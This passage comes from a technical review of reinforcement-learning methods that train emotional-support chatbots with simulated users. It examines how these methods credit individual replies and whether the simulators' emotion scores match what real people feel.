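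NeMo's advantage also depends on the simulated users. On a second set of users with different arousal curves, NeMo scored 73.35 and RLVER 69.85, so NeMo's lead shrank from 12.21 points to 3.50. The imitation stage alone scored 71.63 on these users. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning seems specific to the kind of curve NeMo trained on.

### Needs as a point in space

NeMo can credit each reply separately because it replays the same moment with different replies, but this requires extra simulated turns. MICA, from Zhang and colleagues, scores every reply in an ordinary practice conversation by how far it moves the user towards having their needs met, which removes the need for replays.

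The needs come from a test that Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) present in *EMPA*. They divide what a user wants into three parts:

- **Cognitive:** the agent should understand how the user sees the situation and any conflict in their thinking.
- **Affective:** the agent should validate the user's feelings and soothe their distress.
- **Proactive:** the agent should help the user feel able to act.

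EMPA's scenarios start from real conversations that a paid team held over long periods. A language model picked out moments that called for empathy, with 91% accuracy in a manual check of 200 samples. The model then turned these moments into fictional people with a personality, memories and a crisis. Each person also has a threshold for how much empathy they need before they open up, so that not every simulated user cooperates right away.

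Before the conversation, EMPA estimates how far each of the three needs is from being met. A judge then assesses every reply against written criteria and cites evidence, and a fixed rule converts these assessments into movement along the three axes. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues separate the two steps so that fluent or showy replies don't earn extra credit. A fourth component, the director, steers the simulated user's behavior as the conversation develops.

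They object to a single empathy score mainly because it rewards intensity. An agent can respond very warmly to a user who wants someone to understand a dilemma, score well on every reply, and still leave the user more resistant than before.

#### Distance and progress

In MICA, the three unmet needs are the coordinates of a point, and the origin (0, 0, 0) means that the user has everything they wanted. The distance still to go is

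distance = √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)

Suppose the resigning woman starts at (3, 4, 0), with a cognitive need of 3, an affective need of 4 and no proactive need. Her distance from the origin is √(9 + 16) = 5. The agent then validates her anger, which removes her affective need and moves her to (3, 0, 0), at a distance of 3.

An *absolute* reward measures her current distance and is −3, negative because smaller distances are better. An *incremental* reward measures the reduction in distance and is 5 − 3 = +2. If the agent's next reply achieves nothing, she stays at (3, 0, 0). The absolute reward is −3 again, so this reply scores as well as the good one before it, while the incremental reward is 0.

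If a third reply meets her cognitive need, she reaches the origin and the reply earns 3 − 0 = +3. The increments add up to 2 + 0 + 3 = 5, which is her whole starting distance. This always works, because each intermediate distance appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

(*d*₀ − *d*₁) + (*d*₁ − *d*₂) + … + (*d*ₙ₋₁ − *d*ₙ) = *d*₀ − *d*ₙ

An agent therefore can't raise its total by upsetting the user and then repairing the damage. If it first raises her affective need from 4 to 6, her distance grows to 6.71 and the reply earns −1.71. Bringing her to (3, 0, 0) then earns +3.71, for a total of 2, the same as the direct route. MICA also discounts each later reward by 5% per turn, which lowers the detour's total to 1.81.

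The distance formula also penalizes misdirected support. If the agent gives the woman four points of encouragement she doesn't need, it overshoots on the third axis. Her distance becomes √(9 + 16 + 16) = 6.4, and the reply gets a reward of −1.4.

#### Immediate and delayed credit

A reply can also help by making later progress possible. A question such as "What happened?" may make no progress itself but let the next reply make a lot. MICA therefore gives each reply two scores. The delayed score is the total progress from that reply to the end of the conversation, which MICA compares with the delayed scores of other conversations at the same turn. The immediate score is the reply's own progress, which MICA compares with that of every reply in the group of conversations. The final advantage is the average of the two.

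Here is an invented case with two conversations of two replies each, without discounting:

| Reply | Progress | GRPO on the total | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1, first reply | +2 | +1 | +0.75 |
| Conversation 1, second reply | +1 | +1 | −0.58 |
| Conversation 2, first reply | −1 | −1 | −1.26 |
| Conversation 2, second reply | +3 | −1 | +1.09 |

The first conversation made more progress in total (3 against 2), so ordinary GRPO makes both its replies more likely and both replies in the other conversation less likely, including the best of the four. MICA makes that best reply more likely and the blunder before it less likely.

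The comparison isn't entirely fair because the two users are in different states by the second turn. A reply that follows a blunder has more room to improve the user's state, which may account for part of its +3. NeMo's replays avoid this problem.

#### What MICA achieved

EMPA's 30 test cases allow up to 45 turns, and a case counts as a failure if the user gets worse for five turns in a row. Gemini 2.5 Pro runs these tests, whereas Qwen3-235B ran most of the training. The scores are averages over three training runs:

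| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | MICA | Cases passed with MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 | 26.3 |

GRPO used the same progress scores as MICA but added them up over the conversation. The difference between the two columns therefore comes from how each method distributed credit. For the smallest model, a simpler method that scored each reply only on its immediate progress reached 50.3, so most of the gain came from crediting replies separately and less from MICA's particular mixture.

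An experiment with Qwen3-8B compared an absolute reward, based on the current level, with an incremental reward, based on the change in level. When training compared replies from different turns, the model scored 18.2 with the absolute reward and 38.5 with the incremental reward. When training compared only replies from the same turn, the scores were much closer, at 31.5 and 34.0 respectively. This fits the explanation that the level mostly reflects how far the conversation has already progressed.

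Putting more weight on delayed credit lengthened test conversations from about 27 turns to 32, in both failed and passed cases. A longer conversation isn't necessarily better for the user, though Zhang and colleagues regard sustained support as desirable. In the 12-turn conversation they print, the judge gave eleven of the replies the same score, one point on each axis, and no method of assigning credit can separate good replies from mediocre ones if the judge's scores don't.

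### Credit without counting progress twice

EIBench's simulator already updates its scores for negative emotion and relationship after each reply. Zhu and colleagues use these updates to divide credit among the replies. The progress score of a reply is

progress = ½ · (fall in negative emotion ÷ 100) + ½ · (rise in relationship ÷ 100)

A reply that lowers negative emotion by 8 points and improves the relationship by 4 therefore gets 0.06. The advantage of each reply is then

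advantage = GRPO advantage of the conversation + 15 · (progress of this reply − average progress in the conversation)

Suppose a conversation has a GRPO advantage of +0.5, and its three replies have progress scores of 0.06, −0.02 and 0.05. The average progress is 0.03, so the adjustments are +0.45, −0.75 and +0.30. Adding these to the conversation's advantage gives the replies' advantages, which are 0.95, −0.25 and 0.80. Training makes the second reply less likely even though the conversation went well.

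The adjustments always sum to zero because Zhu and colleagues subtract the average, a step they call centering. Without it, the second reply would have an advantage of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, and training would reinforce a reply that upset the user. The progress scores add up to the total change over the conversation, through the same cancellation as in MICA. The final reward already measures that change, so adding the scores uncentered would count it twice.

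To keep GRPO from magnifying small score differences, they also set a minimum of 0.1 for the standard deviation it divides by. Two conversations that score 0.50 and 0.52 then get advantages of −0.1 and +0.1 instead of −1 and +1.

EIBench covers four kinds of situation: comforting a user (Support), keeping a boundary under pressure (Defense), making up for the agent's mistake (Repair), and building rapport with a stranger (Charm). A score of zero means that the user ends in the same state they started in.

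| Version of Qwen3-8B | Charm | Defense | Repair | Support | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +14.6 | −21.4 | −35.9 | −43.3 | −22.4 |
| Without credit per reply | +22.6 | −16.0 | −14.1 | −6.2 | −4.9 |
| Without centering | +14.2 | −2.0 | +7.8 | +23.6 | +10.0 |
| Without the floor | +37.2 | −11.1 | +10.1 | +30.2 | +14.4 |
| Full method | +37.8 | +0.2 | +15.6 | +43.5 | +22.4 |

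Assigning credit to each reply made the largest difference. Without it, the average conversation still left the user slightly worse off. Defense remained the hardest situation. The full method scored barely above zero on it, while all 15 general models that Zhu and colleagues tested, including much larger ones, scored below zero.

Part of the improvement is specific to the simulator. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro playing the user instead of Qwen3-Max, the same 8-billion-parameter model went from −23.7 to +16.6. A 32-billion-parameter version scored +28.7 with the simulator it had trained on, beating all 15 general models, but scored +18.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, behind seven of them.

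### Scoring criteria that change with the conversation

NeMo derives its weights from a formula about arousal. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, describes CARE, a system that learns them from human preferences. This CARE is unrelated to the 2025 model of the same name in the previous section. Before each reply, a separate model reads the conversation so far and writes a rubric. The rubric gives each of EMPA's three kinds of need a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and lists specific criteria for each kind. A judge model then scores the candidate replies.

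In one case, a father or mother takes a son's withdrawal as proof of having failed as a parent. The rubric gives affective support a weight of 0.45, cognitive 0.30 and proactive 0.25. The reply scores an average of 5, 4.5 and 5 on the criteria for these, so its reward is

0.45 · 5 + 0.30 · 4.5 + 0.25 · 5 = 4.85

In another case, the user has a leaking pipe and a brother who won't respond, and proactive support gets the 0.45.

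The rubric writer first learned from about 1,500 rubrics that a language model had written for existing support conversations. It then trained on 2,800 pairs of replies in which people had chosen the better one. It received a higher reward when its rubric scored the preferred reply above the other, and when the rubric's weights matched the kinds of support in the preferred reply. On 166 new pairs, its rubrics favored the preferred reply 59.4% of the time, the other reply 29.1% of the time, and neither in the rest. Among the pairs where a rubric favored one reply, it was the one people had rejected about a third of the time.

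CARE's developers used this score to replace the rewards in RLVER and MICA. The simulated user still writes the messages, but its reported feelings no longer determine the reward. These are the results on EMPA under three judges, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model:

| Version | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.38 | 15.95 | 22.97 |
| RLVER | 26.05 | 14.65 | 19.19 |
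| MICA (repeated by CARE's developers) | 52.10 | 28.11 | 25.42 |
| MICA with CARE's reward | 94.84 | 81.20 | 36.70 |
| RLVER with CARE's reward | 95.77 | 83.54 | 38.44 |

CARE's reward improves both methods under every judge, but the gain varies widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rates CARE's best agent as almost perfect, while GPT-5.5 rates it as mediocre. Some of this difference may arise because the judge used in training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is related to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

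The developers also removed parts of the rubric and tested the agents on the benchmark from SAGE, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. The full version scored 91.41. With equal weights for the three kinds of support it scored 64.20, and with the same six criteria at every turn it scored 41.62, below ordinary RLVER (46.53). Changing the weights therefore helped, but choosing criteria to suit each turn helped more.

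Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology also preferred CARE when they compared replies from three agents without knowing which agent wrote each one. Excluding ties, they chose the RLVER agent with CARE's reward 51.5% of the time, ordinary RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. But they judged one reply at a time, so the result doesn't show that changing priorities led to better conversations.

The learned weights only partly match the idea that people want comfort first and advice later. On average, affective support starts with the largest weight, and cognitive support overtakes it around the eighth turn. But in CARE, cognitive support mostly means asking questions, paraphrasing and reframing, while advice counts as proactive support, whose weight stays low throughout. The practice conversations also lasted only eight turns, so the agents had little chance to train on what comes after the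 shift.

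## Whether the score measures what a person feels

CARE's best agent scored 95.77 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 38.44 with GPT-5.5. At least one of these judges must be measuring badly how well the agent supports people, but comparing their scores can't show which. Similarly, if a user model gives the woman who wants to resign an emotion score of 70 after the agent applauds her plan, the score alone doesn't show whether 70 is about right.

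### Four ways to check a score

There are four things to compare the score with, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Compare the score with | What a match shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same model's other judgments | The score isn't arbitrary | The model makes the same mistake twice |
| Another model's score | The score doesn't depend on one model's quirks | Both models share the mistake |
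| Onlookers' judgments | Ordinary readers interpret the text the same way | The text doesn't reveal how the person feels |
| The person's own report | The score tracks what the person says they feel | The person is being polite or isn't sure |

If a model has wrongly learned that angry people want praise, its other judgments about an angry user will reflect the same mistake. A second model trained on much the same text may make this mistake too. People reading the conversation may also make it, especially if the user's next message is "thanks, that helps" and only she knows that she typed it to end the conversation.

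A person's own report of what she feels can also be wrong, but it can track physical changes. In Lazarus's film experiments, viewers' heart rate and skin conductance fell along with their reported distress.

A simulated user can't provide a person's own report of her feelings because there is nobody to ask. The closest test would use a real person who reports her feelings after each reply. Researchers would give the simulator her background and the conversation so far, then check whether it predicts her report. The validation of SAGE, MindFlow and EmoLLM relies only on onlookers' judgments.

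### SAGE

SAGE's best-known result is a correlation of 0.82 between its emotion scores and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about relationship quality, used particularly in counseling. It covers how far the helper understands and respects the client, is sincere, and stays positive when the client's mood changes. No person filled in the questionnaire for this result, so the correlation does not compare SAGE's scores with a person's own report.

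Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the thoughts that the simulated user writes when it updates its score, and asked it to rate how well they fitted 12 statements from a short version of the questionnaire. DeepSeek-V3 was also the default simulated user, so the same model wrote the thoughts, set the score and rated the thoughts. The correlation therefore shows only that the scores fit the model's written reasons, as judged by the same model.

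The same goes for a second correlation, of 0.79, with ratings of the conversations. DeepSeek-V3 again rated them, this time on natural flow, attentiveness and depth of connection. The user's messages also reflect the current emotion score, so a rater could infer much of the score from the tone of those messages without assessing the agent at all.

Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 2.5 play the users and compared how each one ranked the same ten models. Rank correlations ranged from 0.84 (between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o) to 0.94 (between DeepSeek-V3 and the thinking version of Gemini), so the ranking doesn't depend much on which model plays the user. But all four follow the scoring rules written into SAGE's scenarios, so they should agree fairly well even if real people would feel differently.

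The comparison with human annotators is the best evidence for SAGE. Four annotators received the same information as the simulator about 100 moments in conversations and judged whether the user's emotion should rise or fall. The simulator agreed with individual annotators 85.3% of the time and with the majority 90.0%. The annotators agreed with each other only 78.5% of the time, so the simulator predicts these judgments about as well as another person would. The annotators also found its predictions and written thoughts reasonable in 89.5% of cases, but this was an easier test because they saw the simulator's answer before judging it.

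These percentages look a little better than they are because some agreement happens by chance. If rises and falls were equally common, two people guessing would agree half the time, and 78.5% would correspond to a kappa of 0.57. The main question also covered only the direction of the change, so a rise of 1 point and a rise of 10 count the same, although the difference matters a great deal when the score is used as a reward. At 85.3% agreement, a typical annotator would have moved the score the other way on one or two turns of a ten-turn conversation.

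The annotators also knew the user's hidden intention, which nobody knows in a real conversation. They judged what an invented character ought to feel, given a full description of that character. Their agreement is decent evidence that SAGE's simulated users react believably.

### MindFlow and EmoLLM

For MindFlow, four college students rated 100 single steps of the simulation from 1 to 5 for reasonableness, judging the user's current need, the change in the user's state and the next message. Bo and colleagues counted any rating of 3 or more as reasonable, so a student who picked numbers at random would find 60% of the steps reasonable on average. The paper says the students also rated the reward, but that the researchers hid its values from them, so it isn't clear what the students were judging in rating it.

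Judging a score by its plausibility is also imprecise. In the previous section's example, a fall in arousal to 0.40 instead of 0.499 might have seemed just as reasonable, but it would have changed the weights in the reward.

Bo and colleagues also scored the same 11 systems with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator instead of DeepSeek-V3.2. The rank correlation between the two sets of printed averages is 0.96, but one row looks wrong. NeMo's three scores under GPT-4o-mini (72.86, 88.28 and 80.57) are identical, to two decimal places, to GPT-4o's scores as a competing agent in another table. If this is a copying error, the check provides no information about NeMo, the system that matters most.

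Without NeMo, the correlation is still 0.95 and RLVER's rank hardly changes, but most of its lead over the untrained model disappears when GPT-4o-mini plays the user instead of DeepSeek-V3.2. The lead in emotional score falls from 12.8 points to 3.0.

A better test uses simulators that don't share MindFlow's theory of arousal and matching support. Bo and colleagues tried two simulators designed by other teams, and NeMo had the highest cognitive score on both. RLVER came third on one and fifth on the other, where it beat the untrained model by only 0.65 points.

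*EmoLLM* separates the roles in training and testing the least. In training, gpt-5-mini is the teacher, the simulated user and the judge. It also turned dialogues into the test scenarios and plays the user at test time, while a separate evaluator, which the paper doesn't name, assigns the scores. If gpt-5-mini has a mistaken idea of what comforts people, the policy learns it from the examples, is rewarded for following it, and is then tested on simulated users who behave as if it were true. The developers' small blinded ranking is the only check by people.

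Even the weakest kind of evidence is shaky here. The evaluator measures the emotional outcome in two ways: whether the conversation reached a satisfactory resolution, and how the user felt at the end. The two should go together. These are the results for four commercial models on emotional support:

| Model | Success | User's final state (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 90.3% | 3.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.8% | 3.49 |
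| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 4.28 |
| gpt-5-nano | 78.4% | 4.41 |

The two models that resolved the most conversations left their users in the worst state. Among the versions of Qwen3-8B, the two measures mostly rise together, so the mismatch isn't general, but the paper doesn't explain it.

Different simulators can also produce opposite results for the same agent. With EmoLLM's simulated users, the untrained Qwen3-8B resolved 88.7% of emotional-support conversations. On EIBench, the same model left the average simulated user seeking support much worse off than at the start (−43.3). The scenarios differ, but the two results probably don't both describe how real people would react to Qwen3-8B.

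### What onlookers miss

The best of this evidence comes from onlookers. How much that matters depends on how well people, or models, can tell from text what the writer feels.

The results from earlier sections aren't encouraging. In *CAREBench*, strangers and models guessed writers' appraisals little better than someone might by always picking the middle of the scale, even though those writers had set out to explain what happened, which chatbot users often don't. Shayegani and colleagues trained a model on participants' own ratings of empathy, but even that model predicted the ratings only roughly. In Jaques and colleagues' study, users wrote happier messages to bots they rated lower.

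*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's ratings of conversations with ratings from the people who took part in them. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 tasks from tau-bench, a test for customer-service agents in which users change flights or return goods. The participants then rated the agent on scales with three to five options, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations.

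GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than the participants did on how human it seemed, 0.83 points higher on whether they would use it again, and 0.15 points lower on task success. It rated the agent as natural where participants had found it robotic. The participants were acting out a role, and the ratings describe an experience rather than an emotion. Still, a user model has to make much the same kind of inference, and GPT-5.1's errors here were mostly overestimates.

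A model's agreement with onlookers doesn't establish how accurately it judges what the person feels. Suppose onlookers correctly identify whether someone feels better or worse 75% of the time, and a model agrees with them 85% of the time. The model could be right anywhere from 60% of the time, if it disagrees with onlookers only when they are right, to 90%, if it disagrees only when they are wrong. So even if we knew how accurate the annotators were, we could infer little about SAGE's accuracy with real people from its 85.3% agreement with them.

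### Simulated users beside real ones

Feelings are hard to observe, but behavior isn't, and a simulator that behaves unlike people is a doubtful source on how they feel.

Zhou and colleagues ran 31 simulators through the tasks the 451 participants had done, with the same agent. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for real people. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. The simulators generally volunteered more information, and when something went wrong they tended to try another approach politely, while people complained. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% at best.

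The researchers combined four aspects of behavior with task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. On communication style alone, it scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. DeepSeek-V3.1 belongs to the same family as SAGE's default simulator. When the researchers put their findings in a prompt for GPT-5-mini, some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

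In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) examined whether simulators cover the range of real user behavior. They took 5,000 real WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user behaved, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 types. They then measured how much the distributions of real and simulated users across these types differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

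| Comparison | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users with other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Real users with the closest simulator | 0.246 | 0.411 |

The closest simulator for writing, UserLM-8b, was trained on WildChat, so even its score of 0.411 may make it look closer to real users than it is. The closest for coding was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often greeted, thanked and praised the assistant in ways that real users rarely did, and failed to reproduce the terse, commanding style of many real users.

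Mehri and colleagues also compared the simulators with one another. In 30% of those comparisons the divergence was below 0.10, far less than the divergence between any simulator and real users. This weakens the evidence from SAGE's four simulators and MindFlow's two, because models that deviate from people in the same way will agree with each other. Zhou and colleagues warn that such agreement can't replace a check with people.

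*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest differences between people and simulated users. In the study, 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with an AI assistant, and simulated users did similar tasks. People gave purely positive feedback in 25% of their conversations and no feedback in 72%, while simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6%. Simulated users also promised to follow the assistant's advice in 96% of conversations, compared with 14% for people.

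Afterwards, both groups rated the assistant's answers from 0 to 2. Onlookers also rated the simulated users' conversations.

| Who rated | Detail | Practical use | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, on their own conversations | 1.997 | 1.997 | 1.908 |
| Onlookers, on the same conversations | 1.873 | 1.820 | 1.614 |
| Real users, on their own conversations | 1.651 | 1.573 | 1.661 |

The first two rows are directly comparable, and the simulated users gave more favorable ratings than the onlookers on every measure. The third row is less directly comparable because the real users talked to a mix of assistants, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models.

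RLVER's untrained model failed in 76% of its conversations with SAGE's simulated users, so these users may well be harder to please than real people. The comparisons with real users don't settle the question, because they cover bookings, code, writing and planning, where few people are in distress. They show that a convincing simulated user can still be far from typical, but not whether a simulator of an upset person is too easy or too hard to please.

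### Whether correct rankings are enough

Defenders of these rewards have a good answer to much of this criticism. Training only requires the score to rank the better reply higher, and a score can do that even when it is far from the true level of anyone's feelings.

The reply is correct if the error is constant. Suppose the woman would really be at 50 after applause and at 55 after hearing about the bonus (invented numbers). A simulator whose scores are always 15 points too high would give 65 and 70. GRPO computes advantages of −1 and +1 from either pair of scores, so the extra 15 points have no effect.

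The error becomes a problem when it depends on the reply. Suppose the woman's true scores would be 50 after applause and 55 after caution. If the simulator adds 20 points for applause and none for caution, it outputs 70 and 55, so training favors applause even though she would have felt better after the cautious reply.

The studies above suggest that such uneven errors are common. GPT-5.1's ratings were more than a point too high on human-likeness and slightly too low on task success, so it would overrate an agent that sounds natural compared with one that gets things done. In Wang and colleagues' planning conversations, real users rated the ones about recipes highest of the four kinds on all three measures, while simulated users rated them lowest on all three. The simulated users' ratings barely differed between tasks on detail and practical use, but they differed clearly on variety, with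 1.588 for recipes and at least 1.973 for everything else. The simulated users failed this test, though it is only a rough one because it compares tasks rather than replies and the assistants differed.

A score can also fail to distinguish between conversations. Those simulated users gave full marks for detail 99.68% of the time. If GRPO compared four such conversations and their ratings were independent, all four would get full marks about 99% of the time, and the policy would then learn nothing from them. SAGE's scale from 0 to 100 leaves much more room for differences.

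The defenders' best evidence is that different evaluators rank whole systems fairly consistently. SAGE's four simulators ranked ten models similarly. Four annotators, blind to which system was which, preferred NeMo's conversations to RLVER's on most measures, as MindFlow did. But training depends on the scores of single replies, which are much less reliable than an average over 100 conversations.

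The same score can be good at ranking systems but barely better than a coin toss at ranking single replies. If each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 points, it will correctly order two replies that truly differ by 5 points only 57% of the time. Averaging over 100 conversations shrinks the error to 2 points, so the average scores will correctly order two systems that truly differ by 5 points 96% of the time.

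The correlation of 0.43 that Shayegani and colleagues found allows a rough estimate for a real reward model. If predictions and ratings both follow a normal distribution, the chance of ranking two randomly chosen conversations correctly is

½ + arcsin(0.43) ÷ π ≈ 0.64

CARE's rubrics, which picked the reply people preferred about two thirds of the time when they favored one, do about as well.

Even 64% seems to be enough if the errors are random, because they cancel out over thousands of comparisons and the noise slows training down without sending it the wrong way. But if the simulator consistently overrates warm replies, more training reinforces the mistake. The most important question is therefore whether the replies that the score misranks have something in common, and readers can't tell this from a single figure for agreement, whether 0.82 or 85.3%.

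Researchers could test whether the score measures what people feel by randomly giving real users one of two kinds of reply, asking how they feel, and checking which kinds the score overrates. They can't show the same person both replies from the same starting point, as NeMo does with its simulated users, so they would have to compare groups. If people's reports have a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between the two kinds of reply requires about 250 people in each group, at the usual 5% significance level.

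## Whether agents trained on simulated users do better with people

A simulated user can be unrealistic and still train a better agent. Suppose the simulated version of the woman who wants to resign is far too polite, but gets annoyed whenever the agent gives advice before asking what happened. Training would teach the agent to ask first, which could help real people even though few of them are that polite. An accurate simulator can also be a poor trainer. If it correctly rates four candidate replies as equally bad, GRPO gets no training signal from them. To find out whether a simulator is useful, researchers have to train an agent on it and then test the agent with people.

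### Changing only the simulated user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a general-purpose assistant. Each training run started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and used GRPO on conversations of up to five turns. Two judge models scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, and the average was the reward. The judges saw the user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it from the messages.

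Only the simulated user differed between training runs. The main comparison used four versions, all built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- **Role-play.** A prompt tells the model to act as a user with a given aim, to keep its requests vague, and to make occasional mistakes.
- **Role-play with a real opening.** The first message comes from a real WildChat conversation, and the model plays the user from then on.
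- **Role-play with personas.** This version also starts with a real message, but the prompt varies. One persona is impatient and never says thank you, one makes frequent typos, and one asks for things the assistant can't do, such as checking a mailbox.
- **Fine-tuned.** The model learned to predict users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It also starts with a real message.

All the conversations in a GRPO group used the same user persona. Otherwise, a conversation with an impatient user might have earned a lower reward than one with an easygoing user, and training would have penalized the assistant for the user's impatience.

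#### What 283 people preferred

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Each person talked to two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. Both assistants answered every message, the person chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from there.

| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant (a tie counts as half) | 95% confidence interval |
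|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned user vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned user vs. trained on role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People liked the assistant no better than the original after it had trained on roughly 100,000 conversations with the role-playing user. Training with the fine-tuned user produced a modest gain. Participants often described that assistant as more natural and more aware of the context, although some found it long-winded when they wanted a short answer.

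The fine-tuned simulated user imitates real users and starts with a real message, while the plain role-playing one invents its first message. The human study can't separate the effects of these two differences, and its participants didn't try an assistant trained with personas.

#### Personas and real messages

Suh and colleagues tested the other versions on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and judge models check it against a list of about 11 requirements.

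| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| None (trained on single replies to real conversations) | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Starting with a real message helped, and so did fine-tuning the simulator. The personas added little. The assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of the time against the one trained with just a real opening message, and the difference from 50% is within the margin of error.

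The assistant in the last row trained without a simulated user. It wrote single replies to stored WildChat conversations, and the same judges scored each reply. On WildBench it did as well as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. WildBench also tests single replies to stored conversations, which gives this assistant some advantage. It did slightly worse in full conversations with simulated users. Still, much of the fine-tuned simulator's benefit may come from exposing the assistant to real people's messages, which developers can do without simulating anyone.

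#### Larger simulators

Assistants trained with larger fine-tuned simulators did better, meeting 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of requirements when the simulator had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. When newer models from the same family role-played personas instead, assistants met 57.5% of requirements with a 14-billion-parameter simulator and 59.2% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Suh and colleagues conclude that size doesn't help role-playing simulators, but their figures allow for a small benefit, since the assistant trained with the larger one won 53.3% of direct comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

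The proposed explanation for the difference is plausible. A larger model writes more fluently, but many real users don't write fluently. Fine-tuning a larger model on real messages makes it better at predicting what people type.

#### Testing with a different simulator

If an assistant has only learned to handle one simulator's habits, its score should drop when it meets another. The researchers paired each trained assistant with each simulator, and with a second fine-tuned simulator that none of the assistants had trained with. It had learned from later conversations, mostly with newer GPT models. The scores come from the judges used in training, rescaled to 100:

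| Assistant trained with | Tested with role-play | Tested with the fine-tuned user | Tested with the second fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-play with personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The three trained assistants scored almost equally well with the role-playing user, but almost ten points separated the best from the worst with the second fine-tuned user. A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would have missed this difference. With the fine-tuned test user, the assistant trained on role-play with real openings also fell further behind at each turn of the conversation.

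Testing with a different simulator is therefore an easy and useful check, but it can still make an assistant look better than it is. The assistant trained on plain role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one with both fine-tuned users, yet people had no preference between the two assistants. The tasks were different, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The assistant may also have learned to produce responses that the two judges score highly, since the same judges were used in training and in the test.

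#### Which kinds of realism matter

Suh and colleagues also measured how closely each simulator's messages resembled real ones on nine measures. Simulators that were closer to real users in message length, meaning and when they ended the conversation generally trained better assistants. Similarity in average word length and capitalization had no clear connection with the results. Role-playing simulators almost never ended the conversation, so the assistants' training with them rarely included users who lost patience and left.

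Even a fine-tuned simulator can become less realistic as the assistant is trained. The simulator learned how people respond to older GPT models, and the assistant's replies may become unlike anything those models wrote. The researchers suggest simulating only a few turns at a time, starting from points in real conversations. NeMo already simulates only one to three turns, but it starts from simulated conversations.

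### What this says about emotion rewards

In this experiment, the simulated user conversed with the agent and separate judges supplied the score, whereas in RLVER the simulated user does both. The experiment is good evidence that unrealistic messages can waste a lot of training, but it didn't test whether a simulated user's reported emotion score is a good reward.

If developers replaced RLVER's simulated users with ones fine-tuned on real messages from people in distress, the agent would train on more realistic behavior. But these simulated users wouldn't output an emotion score, so another model would have to infer one from their messages and could easily get it wrong.

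An unrealistic user could also do more harm in RLVER, which has no separate judge to give a low score to a poor answer that pleases the user. CARE, the system with changing rubrics, is closer to the experiment in this respect.

Still, the 50.6% doesn't predict how people would rate RLVER. RLVER's simulated users have detailed backgrounds and hidden intentions, which the plain role-play users lacked, and comforting someone is a different task from drafting a blog post. The choice of simulator made the largest difference on WildBench's open-ended tasks, such as creative writing (12.9 percentage points), and no significant difference on mathematics and coding. Emotional support is also open-ended, so realistic simulated users probably matter there too.

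### Where people took part in NeMo's tests

Bo and colleagues call one of their tests of NeMo "Sim2Real", meaning that it checks whether training on simulated users carries over to real dialogue. The test uses PsyDial, a collection of counseling dialogues, rather than live users. An automatic evaluation rates each model's replies to these dialogues from 1 to 5 on nine supportive skills.

| Model | Overall | Empathy | Guidance |
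|---|---|---|---|
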